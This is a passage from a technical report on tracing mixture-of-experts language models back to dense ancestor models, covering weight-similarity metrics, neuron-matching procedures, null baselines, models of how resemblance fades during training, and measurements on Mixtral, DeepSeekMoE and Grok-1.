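Subtracting the average diagonal entry from every diagonal entry fixes this. For random weights, the cosine then averages 0 with a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.00035 for Mixtral. If an expert has drifted evenly from its ancestor to a source similarity of ρ, the corrected Gram similarity is about ρ², so a source similarity of 0.6 gives 0.36. If the developer instead redrew a share r of whole neurons at their old scale, the Gram similarity is about 1 − r. Redrawing half the neurons therefore gives 0.5, while even drift to the same source similarity of 0.5 gives 0.25.

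The size of a Gram matrix also doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the inspector can compare a small expert directly with a large dense network. An expert that exactly copies m of the network's h neurons has a corrected similarity of about √(m/h) to the whole network. For *Mamoda2.5*, where m is 1,024 and h is 14,336, this is 0.27.

All these values assume random weights, so the inspector needs to run the same comparison on unrelated trained models before treating a small Gram similarity as evidence.

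### The matching procedure

The full procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. **List the possible sources.** These may be the ancestor's whole feed-forward network, its slices, the networks of several dense models or the experts of another MoE model. Their token vectors must have the same length as the suspect model's.
2. **Compare experts with sources.** Compute the corrected Gram similarity for each pair. This gives a table with one row per expert and one column per source.
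3. **Match experts to sources.** With a single source, there is nothing to match. If each source should have exactly one expert, solve a linear assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the developer duplicated the sources, list each source as many times as it was copied, or simply pick the best source for each expert.
4. **Compare neurons.** For each matched pair, join every neuron's gate row, up row and down column into one long vector. Compute the similarity between each neuron of the expert and each neuron of the source.
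5. **Match neurons.** Solve a linear assignment problem on this second table.
6. **Apply the order and measure again.** Reorder the gate, up and down matrices in the same way, and then compute the source similarity. Keep the similarity of every matched neuron as well as the average.
7. **Repeat the procedure on unrelated networks** to find out how high the similarity gets by chance.

Steps 3 and 5 are exact. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best of the N factorial ways to pair N items with N others, in time that grows with N³. Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, used another exact method, the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, to align experts with each other in order to store some as small corrections to others. A correction is needlessly large if corresponding neurons are in different places. They chose the order with the smallest total squared distance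 between joined neuron vectors. Reordering does not change the lengths of the vectors, so this is also the order with the largest total inner product.

The joined vectors matter because a real neuron reordering moves all three parts together. Lo and colleagues reordered the three matrices separately, which can produce three different orders that no single reordering of the network could explain. Separate matching is still useful as a check. If two networks are unrelated and their gate and up matrices are independent, the orders found from those matrices agree on about one neuron on average, however many neurons there are. Agreement on thousands of neurons would be strong evidence of inheritance.

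Matching whole networks can be much harder than matching a single expert. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which developed the weight-matching method that Tran and colleagues use for neurons, aligns networks with many hidden layers. The best order for one layer depends on the orders of the layers before and after it, so the method updates one layer at a time until nothing changes. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which uses this alignment to prepare data for a model that generates network weights, notes that finding the best orders for all layers jointly is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. An expert has only one hidden layer, so as long as the entries of the token vector are in the same order in both models, there is only one order to find, and the assignment gives the best one.

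### From two MoE models to a dense ancestor

Tran and colleagues designed their algorithm for two MoE models with the same number of experts of the same size. They match the experts by router rows or by Gram matrices, then align the neurons of each matched pair. An inspector looking for a dense ancestor has to change several parts of this algorithm.

A dense model has no router, so the inspector can match experts only by their weights. With a single ancestor, the expert assignment is also unnecessary. If the inspector listed the ancestor n times and solved the assignment problem, all the columns of the table would be identical and every order would have the same total.

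The neuron table may also be rectangular. For *Mamoda2.5*, it has 1,024 rows for an expert's neurons and 14,336 columns for the ancestor's. Each expert neuron is matched to a different ancestor neuron, which leaves 13,312 ancestor neurons unmatched. Standard assignment methods can handle such tables, in time that grows with the larger dimension times the square of the smaller one. Matching a *Mamoda2.5* expert therefore takes roughly 200 times less work than matching a full-size expert to the same ancestor.

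Zhu and colleagues matched networks of different widths to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to build each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. They matched neurons by their activations (how strongly they respond to inputs) because the two models' token vectors also differ in length. Upcycling normally keeps the length of the token vector, so an inspector can match the weights directly.

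The positions of the matched neurons in the ancestor may show how the experts were made. In *Marco-MoE*, each expert begins as a slice of consecutive neurons, so an expert's surviving neurons should all match neurons in the same block of the ancestor. In *Mamoda2.5*, the matches are scattered, because each expert takes the first 1,024 positions of a random permutation seeded by the expert's number. If the developers restarted the generator with the same seed in every layer, an expert would contain neurons from the same positions throughout the model, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

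Redrawn neurons have no true counterpart, but the assignment still gives them partners. As with unshuffled experts, the inspector should therefore look at each neuron's similarity as well as the average.

### Testing the expert-matching step

Tran and colleagues tested both ways of ordering experts on 12-layer vision transformers. In one layer, they replaced the feed-forward network with a randomly initialized MoE layer of four experts and trained only that layer. They repeated this with different random seeds and compared pairs of the resulting models. Four experts have 24 possible orders, so they could try them all, aligning the neurons after each reordering.

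They ranked the orders by the loss barrier. To measure it, they moved in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and recorded how far the error rose above the level expected from the two endpoints. A low barrier means the models' weights can be averaged with little added error. They tested 24 settings, combining three kinds of MoE layer, two image datasets and four positions for the new layer.

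| Method | Mean rank among 24 orders | Range over settings |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights (Gram matrices) | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.6 |
| Router rows | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.2 |
| Random order | 12.5 expected | – |

Neither method reliably found the best order, but both usually came close. On a scale where 0 is the barrier of the best order and 100 is the barrier with no alignment, neither method averaged above 5.1 in any setting. An inspector comparing two MoE models can therefore use both and check whether they agree. A dense ancestor has no router, which leaves only the weight-based method, so it is reassuring that this method does about as well as the router-based one.

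Skipping expert matching raised the barrier much more. In language models trained on the One Billion Word dataset, full matching gave barriers of 0.004 to 0.007. Aligning the neurons without first matching the experts gave average barriers of 0.14 to 0.86, although these varied a lot between pairs of models.

The MoE layers in these experiments had separate random starting weights, so no expert had a real counterpart in the other model, and the methods could only match experts that had come to play similar roles. The experiments therefore do not measure how often the methods identify a true ancestor. Inherited experts should be easier to match, as long as much of the original weights remains. Alignment also made these independently initialized layers compatible enough to average with little loss, so a successful alignment does not prove inheritance. The inspector still has to compare the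 similarity after matching with the similarity that matching produces between unrelated models.

The total time grows as n³ + nh³, where n is the number of experts and h the number of neurons in each. For a Mixtral layer, n³ is only 512, while nh³ is about 24 trillion, so almost all of the time is spent matching neurons. Matching is much faster with fine-grained experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that Chakrabarti and colleagues compressed, has 128 experts of 768 neurons per layer, so nh³ is about 58 billion.

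An inspector can avoid most of this computation by sampling. Checking 100 of an expert's neurons against all 14,336 neurons of an ancestor takes only 1.4 million comparisons. If most of the 100 have one partner far more similar than any other, there is little doubt about the match. The inspector needs a full assignment mainly when the similarities are low and several neurons have the same closest partner.

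### A worked example with two experts

Suppose a token vector has only one entry, so each neuron has one gate weight, one up weight and one down weight. The ancestor has three neurons. A developer copied them into two experts, trained both a little and shuffled the neurons within each.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | (−1, 1, 2) |
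| Expert A | (0, 3, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Expert B | (2, 0, 1) | (−1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, −1) |

The inspector starts with expert A and computes the inner product of each of its neurons with each of the ancestor's.

| Expert A | Ancestor neuron 1 | Ancestor neuron 2 | Ancestor neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1 | 7 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Neuron 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the networks position by position means adding up the diagonal, −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so expert A seems unrelated to the ancestor. The six possible orders have totals of 0, 4, 5, 21, 0 and 12. The highest total, 7 + 4 + 10 = 21, comes from pairing A's neurons 1, 2 and 3 with the ancestor's neurons 2, 3 and 1. The squared weights add up to 24 in expert A and 21 in the ancestor, so the source similarity after matching is 21/√(24 × 21), or 0.94.

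For expert B, the position-by-position total is 8, which gives a similarity of 0.39. The best order swaps its second and third neurons, raising the total to 19 and the similarity to 0.93. Expert B looked somewhat related before matching only because its first neuron had stayed in place.

Sibling similarity also rises, from 0.37 with the neurons as they are to 0.87 once both experts are in the ancestor's order. The 0.87 equals the product of their two source similarities, as expected of experts that drift independently. If the developer also swaps experts A and B, the source similarities of 0.94 and 0.93 switch places in the list, but the conclusion stays the same.

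### The null baseline after matching

For random weights, one can estimate how much the search for the best match raises the similarity between unrelated networks. The cosine between two unrelated vectors with d entries is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The chance that it exceeds t standard deviations falls approximately as e^(−t²/2). Among m candidates, about m·e^(−t²/2) will exceed that level. The best candidate lies near the point where this number is 1, so t = √(2 ln m), and the best chance similarity is about

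√(2 ln m / d)

A row of one Mixtral matrix has 4,096 entries, and there are 14,336 candidates. Since ln 14,336 is 9.57, the formula gives √(19.14/4,096), or 0.07. This is slightly too high for numbers of this size, and the average best match is closer to 0.06. Joining the gate row, up row and down column gives a vector with three times as many entries, which lowers the baseline by a factor of √3.

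| Expert size | Neurons (m) | Token vector entries | One matrix | All three parts joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1,408 | 2,048 | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 768 | 2,048 | 0.081 | 0.047 |

Without matching, two unrelated Mixtral-sized matrices have an expected cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.00013. After matching, almost every neuron has a partner with a similarity of about 0.06, so the cosine of the whole matrix is also about 0.06. This is more than 400 standard deviations above the unmatched baseline, even though the networks are unrelated. In the toy example, where vectors have only three entries, the best order would give unrelated networks an average similarity of about 0.4.

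The higher baseline limits what an inspector can detect. A neuron that still has a similarity of 0.6 to its source stands out clearly from chance matches at 0.04. If the true similarity has fallen to 0.03, a wrong partner will usually score higher, and the assignment will pick it. The test is far more sensitive if the developer leaves the neurons in their original order, because averaging over millions of weights can reveal even a similarity of 0.01. Shuffling therefore does little to hide the ancestor of a recently upcycled model, but it could hide one that long training has almost erased. Gram matrices may extend the range slightly. For random weights of Mixtral's size, a corrected Gram similarity of 0.001, which corresponds to a source similarity of about 0.03, is three standard deviations above zero.

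The similarity between unrelated trained weights can exceed the theoretical baseline, so the inspector also needs a measured one. The inspector can get it by matching the suspect experts to unrelated dense models with the same dimensions or, if there are none, to a layer of the suspected ancestor from a different depth. A baseline from another layer may be somewhat too high, because all layers of a model read from and write to the same token vector, but that makes the test more cautious. Randomly shuffling the neurons of one model gives a good baseline for unmatched weights but doesn't work here, because the assignment undoes the shuffle and returns the same similarity as before.

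Experts that respond to similar inputs may have somewhat similar gate matrices without having a common source. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that tend to be active together have slightly more similar gate matrices, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.21 depending on the layer. For up and down matrices, the correlation was close to zero. Shared function could therefore plausibly explain a weak resemblance that appears only in the gate matrices. Inheritance is more likely if the resemblance also appears in the up and down matrices.

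### Matching experts by routing behavior

Experts can also be matched by when the router uses them. He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RouteMark*, developed this approach for MoE models made by merging several fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They wanted to find out whether someone had reused individual experts from such a model. The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same sets of probe inputs, one for each task that the original experts were trained on.
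2. For each expert, record its average router score on every task in every layer, and subtract the average over all experts. From these scores, also calculate which tasks the expert is preferred for.
3. Compare the resulting profiles. A reused expert should closely match one original expert, while a new one should match none of them particularly well.

The profiles do not depend on the order of neurons or experts, and subtracting the average removes any common shift of the router scores. After a reordering that left the model's behavior unchanged, the similarity was 1.000. It was still 0.956 after 8,000 steps of further training and 0.922 after the pruning method WANDA removed 30% of the weights. Two weight-based measures, applied expert by expert, fell to 0.001 and 0.000 after the reordering, but He, Shen and colleagues did not align the neurons before applying these measures. If only neurons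 within experts had moved, assigning each neuron to its counterpart would have restored a perfect match.

*RouteMark* cannot trace an upcycled model to a dense ancestor, because the ancestor has no router to produce a profile. Plain upcycling also starts with a random router, so the upcycled model inherits no routing behavior. The method is better suited to comparing two MoE models, but it needs probes that give different experts different profiles. The CLIP experts each had a known task, and the probes covered those tasks. Mixtral's experts have no obvious subject specialties, so probes sorted by subject would probably give them similar profiles.

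## Controlled training runs on how fast the resemblance fades

Once an inspector has undone any reordering, the remaining similarity depends on how far training has moved the experts since upcycling. Few papers have measured this movement under known training settings. Two simple models help interpret their results. One describes drift in general, and the other describes weight decay, a part of ordinary training that steadily shrinks old weights. Both are new calculations, and some of their assumptions don't hold in real training.

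### Experts that drift independently

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DeRS*, write the weights of expert i after training as the ancestor's weights plus a change:

W_i = W + Δ_i

Suppose each expert's change is r times as long as W and orthogonal to W and to the other experts' changes. Unrelated directions are very nearly orthogonal when there are millions of weights. Source similarity is then a = 1/√(1 + r²) and sibling similarity is a², as with random noise added at step zero.

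Averaging the N experts of a layer leaves W intact, while the changes partly cancel. Their average has a squared length of only r²‖W‖²/N. Since r² = 1/a² − 1, the average expert has a similarity to the ancestor of

1/√(1 + (1/a² − 1)/N)

If source similarity is 0.6, each expert has moved by 1.33 times the length of the original weights, and sibling experts have a similarity of 0.36 to each other. The average of eight such experts still has a similarity of 0.90 to the original weights. An inspector can use this average to partly reconstruct a dense network that its developer never published, and to check whether two suspect models came from the same network.

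| Source similarity (a) | Sibling similarity (a²) | Average of 8 experts to ancestor | Average of 64 experts to ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The reconstruction works only if the experts' neurons are in the same order. If the developer shuffled each expert separately, the inspector must first match the experts to one another, and siblings resemble each other less than they resemble the ancestor. In the last row, sibling similarity is 0.01, below the 0.04 that matching produces by chance for neurons of Mixtral's size, so shuffling would make this reconstruction impossible.

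### Drift that all experts have in common

In practice, the changes are unlikely to be fully independent. All the experts learn from the same collection of text, and the router may send similar tokens to several of them. *Marco-MoE* points out that identical copies start with the same gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Much of the early drift may therefore be the same for every expert.

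To include this, add a common change C to every expert, so that W_i = W + C + Δ_i. If C is c times as long as W and orthogonal to everything else, the two similarities become

source = 1/√(1 + c² + r²)

sibling = (1 + c²)/(1 + c² + r²) = a²(1 + c²)

Sibling similarity is now higher than a². If source similarity is 0.6 and half of the squared movement is common, sibling similarity rises from 0.36 to 0.68. An inspector who lacks the ancestor and takes the square root to estimate source similarity gets 0.82 instead of 0.6. Averaging also works less well, because it cannot remove C. The average of eight experts has a similarity of 0.71 to the ancestor, and even an unlimited number of experts would raise it only to 0.73.

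The square root of sibling similarity is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of source similarity. An inspector who has the ancestor can measure both similarities and solve for the common part, c, using c² = sibling/a² − 1, where a is the source similarity.

Common drift is probably strongest in models made by duplicating the experts of a smaller MoE model. In Dwivedi and colleagues' method, the copies start with almost the same router scores, so a router that picks two experts will at first often pick both copies, which then train on the same text.

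### How weight decay erodes the inherited part

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer (a procedure for turning gradients into weight changes). At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight w slightly and adds an update u based on the gradients:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηu

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, and λ is the weight decay. After many steps, the inherited part of the weights has been through the factor 1 − ηλ once per step. Each factor is very close to 1, so their product is approximately

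s = exp(−Σηλ)

where the sum runs over all steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the inherited part. After 100,000 steps the sum is 3, and e⁻³, or about 5%, is left. At 4.2 million tokens per step, this takes about 420 billion tokens.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking alone does not lower it. It falls as unrelated new weights replace the old ones. If the new part is orthogonal to the old, source similarity equals s when the expert ends up the same length as the ancestor's network, and 2s when it ends up half as long. The inspector can measure both lengths and correct for the difference.

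Gradients may also restore part of what decay removes. Once a dense model has settled late in training, its weights hardly shrink because the gradient updates roughly cancel the decay. The same can happen after upcycling. If decay weakens a useful neuron, the error rises and the gradient strengthens the neuron again. Restored weights affect the cosine in the same way as weights that survived, so source similarity can stay far above s. This works only for neurons that are still useful to their expert on the new data.

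The number of training steps matters as well as the number of tokens. A developer who trains on the same text in batches eight times as large takes an eighth of the steps, and at the same learning rate, s is 0.69 instead of 0.05.

### Short fine-tuning

Fine-tuning barely changes the experts. Huang and colleagues examined MoE-LLaVA-Phi, a 5-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. Its developers took a dense language model with 2.7 billion weights, replaced the feed-forward network in every other block with four copies, then fine-tuned the model on LLaVA-mix-665k, a dataset of about 665,000 examples. In the first and last MoE layers, source and sibling similarities were all above 0.999. Under the drift model, this means training changed the experts by less than 4.5% of their length.

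This comparison starts from a dense model that had already been fine-tuned on image data. Someone with only the original language model would also measure the changes from that fine-tuning, though those are probably small too. He et al. mention that Llama 2's chat version has a similarity close to 1 with the base model it was fine-tuned from.

The fine-tuned experts match the a² rule, but this is very weak evidence for it. When a is 0.9995, for example, a² is only 0.0005 lower, so almost any mixture of common and independent drift would fit.

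Huang and colleagues also found that most of the change was unnecessary. Randomly removing most entries of each Δ_i and scaling up the rest cut the size of an MoE layer by 65% without reducing performance. In another experiment, they trained one shared feed-forward network with a small correction for each expert. This added 1.1 million weights to the dense model instead of 2.5 billion, and the average benchmark score was 61.1, compared with 60.8 for ordinary upcycling. A model in this format is easy to inspect because the inspector can compare the separate shared network directly with a candidate ancestor.

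### Learning rate and source similarity over 110 billion tokens

He et al. provide the most useful measurement of how closely an upcycled model still resembles its source after longer training. They started from Nemotron 2B, a dense NVIDIA model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens while its learning rate fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002. They upcycled it and trained it on 110 billion tokens of the same data, either keeping the learning rate at its final low value or raising it and letting it fall again.

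The last column below gives two values of s for each schedule. The lower is for batches of 2.1 million tokens and the higher for 4.2 million, two of the batch sizes He and colleagues tried. They do not report their weight decay, so the estimates use the common value of 0.1.

| Learning rate after upcycling | Measured source similarity | Weight-decay estimate (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.00002 | Close to 1 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
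| From 0.0001 down to 0.00002 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| From 0.0002 down to 0.00002 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.56 to 0.75 |

The estimate is roughly right, but it predicts too much change at the lowest learning rate and too little at the middle one. Gradients that restore what weight decay removes could explain the first error, because the dense model had finished training at that learning rate and decay and updates were probably still in balance. The second error suggests that updates added new components to the weights faster than decay removed old ones, which increased the experts' weight norms. Neither explanation is certain, since the true weight decay could also account for part of the mismatch.

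He et al. compared the models layer by layer, averaging over the experts within each MoE layer, and then averaged over all layers to get a single number. That number doesn't show any difference between early and late layers. If the average included the attention layers, the experts alone could be more or less similar to the ancestor than 0.6 to 0.7.

In the drift model, a source similarity of 0.6 to 0.7 means the experts moved by 1.0 to 1.3 times their original length. Sibling similarity should be between 0.36 and 0.49 if the experts drifted independently, and higher if they shared part of the drift. He and colleagues found that the experts stayed very similar to each other at the low constant learning rate and became more diverse at higher rates, but they did not publish the sibling similarities needed to test the rule.

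The higher learning rates also produced better models. The constant-rate run started with a much lower error but leveled off, and the others overtook it. A developer who wants the best model therefore has a reason to choose a schedule that removes more of the evidence. Even so, after 110 billion tokens the remaining similarity was far above any plausible null baseline.

### Sibling similarity over 300 billion tokens

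In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tracked how similar the experts were to each other during training. They first trained a dense model with 0.3 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They then built MoE models with eight experts from its checkpoints at 100 and 300 billion tokens and trained each on another 300 billion. They also trained an MoE model with the same architecture from random weights.

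| Starting point | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Dense checkpoint at 300 billion tokens | Constant at 0.0003 |
| Dense checkpoint at 300 billion tokens | From 0.0012 down to 0.0003 |
| Dense checkpoint at 100 billion tokens | From 0.0018 down to 0.0003 |
| Random weights | From 0.003 down to 0.0003 |

Sibling similarity fell during training in all the upcycled models. It was highest in the model with the low constant learning rate, which also performed worst. Wei and colleagues plot the curves without stating the values, so the plot supports the general pattern but does not provide a rate of decay.

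The weight-decay model predicts the same ordering. For schedules of this shape, the average learning rate is about halfway between the highest and lowest values, so the averages in the second and third runs were 2.5 and 3.5 times that of the first. If the first run kept a share s of the inherited weights, the others kept s^2.5 and s^3.5. If s were 0.8, the sibling similarities would be 0.64, 0.33 and 0.21. The third run also started from a less mature checkpoint, so its learning rate was not the only difference.

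In the model that started from random weights, sibling similarity stayed at zero throughout training, even though all eight experts learned from the same text for 300 billion tokens. Training on common data therefore did not make the weights of unrelated experts converge. This supports treating a clearly positive sibling similarity as a sign of copying, provided the inspector also considers whether the developer duplicated experts from a smaller MoE model.

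Training on similar data did not lead independently initialized experts to the same weights. Restoring gradients can therefore hold an expert near its ancestor while enough of the inherited structure remains, but there is no reason to expect training to bring that structure back once it is gone.

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers monitor expert similarity when training upcycled models. Developers who do so will have records of how the similarity changed, which could help an inspector with access to training logs.

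### Runs that measured routing or error instead of weights

Nakamura and colleagues trained their upcycled models for longer, on 500 billion tokens. They studied how the router used the experts and did not report weight similarities, but they gave enough detail to estimate the effect of weight decay. The weight decay was 0.1, and the learning rate fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002, averaging 0.00011. The batches contained 2.1 million tokens for the smallest model and 4.2 million for the two larger ones.

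| Model | Steps | Inherited share left (s) | Source similarity, plain copies | Source similarity, half the neurons redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 152 million | 238,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 8 × 1.5 billion | 119,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 3.7 billion | 119,000 | 0.27 | Not trained | 0.13 |

These estimates assume that the experts keep their length and that gradients restore none of the resemblance. The estimated similarities are all still detectable if the neurons remain in the ancestor's order. In the larger models, the neurons that Drop-Upcycling keeps should also remain distinct from those it redraws. In the middle-sized model, kept neurons would have a similarity of about 0.27 to the ancestor, while redrawn ones would be near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.013. In the smallest model, the two groups would overlap somewhat. Nakamura and colleagues have published their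 checkpoints, code and logs, so anyone could test these predictions.

In the plain upcycled model with 8 × 1.5 billion weights, two experts per layer received nearly all the tokens, and most of the others received few or none. The developers had balanced the use of experts over the whole model, not within each layer. An expert that never receives a token has no gradients, so AdamW can shrink it but cannot change its direction, and its source similarity stays at 1 however long training continues. An inspector should therefore check the most similar expert in each layer as well as the average, because a single unused expert could identify the ancestor.

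Balancing within each layer removes most of this effect. After 40 billion tokens with that method, the plain upcycled model used its experts almost equally in every layer except the last. All its experts would then drift. Each expert receives only part of every batch, so its gradients are noisier than a dense model's. Wei and colleagues calculate that if a router chooses two of 32 experts, each expert receives a sixteenth of the batch on average. Noise that differs between experts adds to the independent part of their drift.

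Dwivedi and colleagues used the model's error to infer how far copied experts had separated. In a model with about a billion weights, they doubled the number of experts from 32 to 64 and measured how much of the gap to a 64-expert model trained from random weights the enlarged model closed. It had closed 35% after 5,000 further steps, 64% after 13,000, 84% after 25,000 and 98% after 51,000. In a larger experiment, the model with duplicated experts overtook the original 32-expert model within 22 billion tokens of further training.

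Copies that stayed identical would add no useful capacity, so they must have learned to do different things. But the error does not measure how far their weights moved. The tiny corrections used by Huang and colleagues worked as well as fully separate experts, at least in fine-tuning, so a duplicated expert could become useful while remaining almost identical to its source.

*Router Upcycling* measures the cosine similarity of experts' outputs. In layers 22 and 23, this similarity was about 4% lower with its modified router than with plain upcycling. This measure is unaffected by neuron order, but it is weaker evidence of inheritance because two unrelated networks can learn to produce similar outputs.

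### Beyond a few hundred billion tokens

No published run, including those from 2026, appears to give a full curve of source similarity against training tokens for an upcycled model. He et al. report final values after 110 billion tokens, and Wei et al. plot sibling similarity up to 300 billion tokens in a very small model. For training on a trillion tokens or more, there are only extrapolations.

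Extrapolations depend heavily on how the drift accumulates. If the changes behave like a random walk, with each step in an unrelated direction, r² grows in proportion to the number of steps. If weight decay dominates and gradients restore none of what it removes, source similarity falls exponentially. The table extends both patterns from a similarity of 0.65 after 110 billion tokens, the middle of the range that He and colleagues measured, assuming the same batch size and average learning rate.

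| Tokens after upcycling | Random walk | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 110 billion | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 300 billion | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 500 billion | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 5 trillion | 0.13 | Below 0.001 |

If the resemblance fades like a random walk, an inspector could still find a match after a trillion tokens, even among shuffled neurons. Under exponential decay, the inspector could detect the ancestor at that point only if the neurons were still in order, and probably could not detect it at all after 5 trillion tokens. We can't yet tell which pattern is right, because both fit the only measured value, at 110 billion tokens.

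He and colleagues trained a model upcycled from a dense model with 15 billion weights on a trillion tokens, but they report no weight similarity for it. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and fell almost to zero, so its average was about 0.00015. With a weight decay of 0.1, s would be 0.03 for batches of 4.2 million tokens and 0.64 for batches of 34 million. They tested both batch sizes on the smaller model. An inspector who knew only the number of training tokens therefore couldn't tell whether to expect a clear match or almost none.

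How much training the ancestor had may also affect how fast the resemblance fades. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with small MoE models started from dense models that had different amounts of training. Its explanation for the error curves is that copies of a heavily trained network are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to diversify. If this is right, the resemblance should fade more slowly in models built from today's heavily trained dense models. Testing this directly would require weight similarities from several such runs with the same learning-rate schedule.

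The very long training runs that are most likely to erase the resemblance to a dense ancestor also benefit least from upcycling. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an upcycled model's lead over one trained from random weights lasted only about 500 billion tokens. The Olmo-core developers planned a much longer run and saw no compelling reason to start from a dense model. A developer may still upcycle before a long run, for instance to get a usable model early.

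## What has been measured in released models

Lo and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of expert weights in released MoE models. They examined Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeekMoE (16 billion weights), xAI's Grok-1 (314 billion weights) and the dense model Mistral 7B. DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 started from random weights. Mistral, which made both Mixtral and Mistral 7B, had not announced how it trained Mixtral.

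### Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1

Lo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between every pair of experts in each layer, separately for the gate, up and down matrices. They also compared each Mixtral expert with Mistral 7B's feed-forward network in the same layer. All three matrices gave similar results.

| Model | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Sibling similarity | Similarity to Mistral 7B |
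|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 14,336 | 0.2 to 0.4 | About 0.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 64 routed, 2 shared | 1,408 (routed) | Close to 0 | Not compared |
| Grok-1 | 8 | 32,768 | Close to 0 | Not compared |

DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 provide a baseline for sibling similarity from real weights. For source similarity, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 0.003 between a compressed copy of Mistral 7B and an unrelated model of the same shape. Mixtral's 0.6 is about 200 times that.

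Sibling similarity is typically 0.6 across Mixtral as a whole, but it is lower in deep layers, especially the 22nd to the 30th of the 32, and rises again in the last layer. An inspector who can check only a few layers should therefore start with early ones.

In some layers, one Mixtral expert is unlike the other seven and is also less similar to Mistral 7B than they are. The drift model predicts this combination. If most experts have a source similarity of 0.6 and one has 0.3, its similarity to the others should be about 0.18, while theirs to each other should be about 0.36. Expert 3 is the outlier most often. This is some evidence that Mistral did not renumber the experts separately in each layer, since that would have scattered the outliers over all eight numbers.

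The router selects these outliers less often than other experts and tends to give them low scores. In Mixtral, they moved furthest from the ancestor, even though an expert that never receives a token should keep its original direction. This may be because optimizers such as AdamW scale each update by the recent size of the gradients. An expert with few, noisy gradients can then move as far as a frequently used one, but less consistently in useful directions.

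Lo and colleagues also measured two kinds of similarity between experts that an inspector could mistake for good evidence of copying. For the first, they averaged all the neurons of each expert into a single row and compared these averages. For the gate matrices of DeepSeekMoE, the similarity sometimes exceeded 0.4, even though the experts had started from random weights and their full matrices were unrelated. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes the neurons and keeps what they have in common, which may be similar in all experts after training. The second was similarity of outputs. In Grok-1, experts with unrelated weights produced very similar outputs for the same tokens.

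### Neuron order in Mixtral's experts

A similarity close to 0 could also mean that two related experts have their neurons in different orders. To check this, Lo and colleagues used the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm to find the neuron order that makes two experts most similar. They did this only for selected layers because the computation is heavy.

Kendall's τ measured how much the best order of the neurons differed from the original. It is the share of neuron pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed, so τ is 1 if nothing moves and about 0 if the new order is random.

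| Model | Average τ | Similarity after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.75 | Almost unchanged |
| DeepSeekMoE | −0.0002 | Around 0.01 |
| Grok-1 | −0.0003 | Around 0.01 |

For DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, matching increased the similarity substantially in relative terms, but it remained on the order of 0.01, so these experts are not shuffled copies of each other. The search alone can explain the increase, since the formula for chance matches gives at most about 0.08 for one matrix of DeepSeekMoE and 0.06 for one of Grok-1.

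In Mixtral, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of neuron pairs kept their order. If some neurons stayed in place and the others moved to random positions, about 80% must have stayed. For most neurons, then, the best match in another expert is the neuron with the same index. Neurons with the same index in different Mixtral experts also tend to respond to a token with similar strength, which rarely happens in DeepSeekMoE.

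*SlimMoE* (2025), a paper on compressing MoE models, reports the same pattern from a simpler test. For each neuron in one randomly chosen expert, the test finds the most similar neuron in another expert from the same model. The best matches were much closer in Mixtral than in Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer. Mixtral's matching neurons also tended to be in the same position in both experts, while Phi-3.5-MoE had no such correspondence. The test came out of work on pruning, in which removing whole experts had harmed Phi-3.5-MoE more than earlier studies had found for Mixtral. If Mixtral's experts are partly copies of each other, that would explain why it can lose some of them more easily.

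Because Lo and colleagues reordered the gate, up and down matrices separately, the similarity after matching may be higher than any real reordering could achieve. The negative results for DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 still hold, since similarity stayed low despite this extra freedom. For Mixtral, however, we can't tell from an average τ whether the same neurons moved in all three matrices. Joining each neuron's three parts before matching would also weaken chance matches, so some of the neurons that moved would probably return to their original places. The 80% is therefore likely an underestimate.

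Both tests also matched experts only with each other. Matching them with Mistral 7B should work better, because their similarity to it is about twice their similarity to each other.

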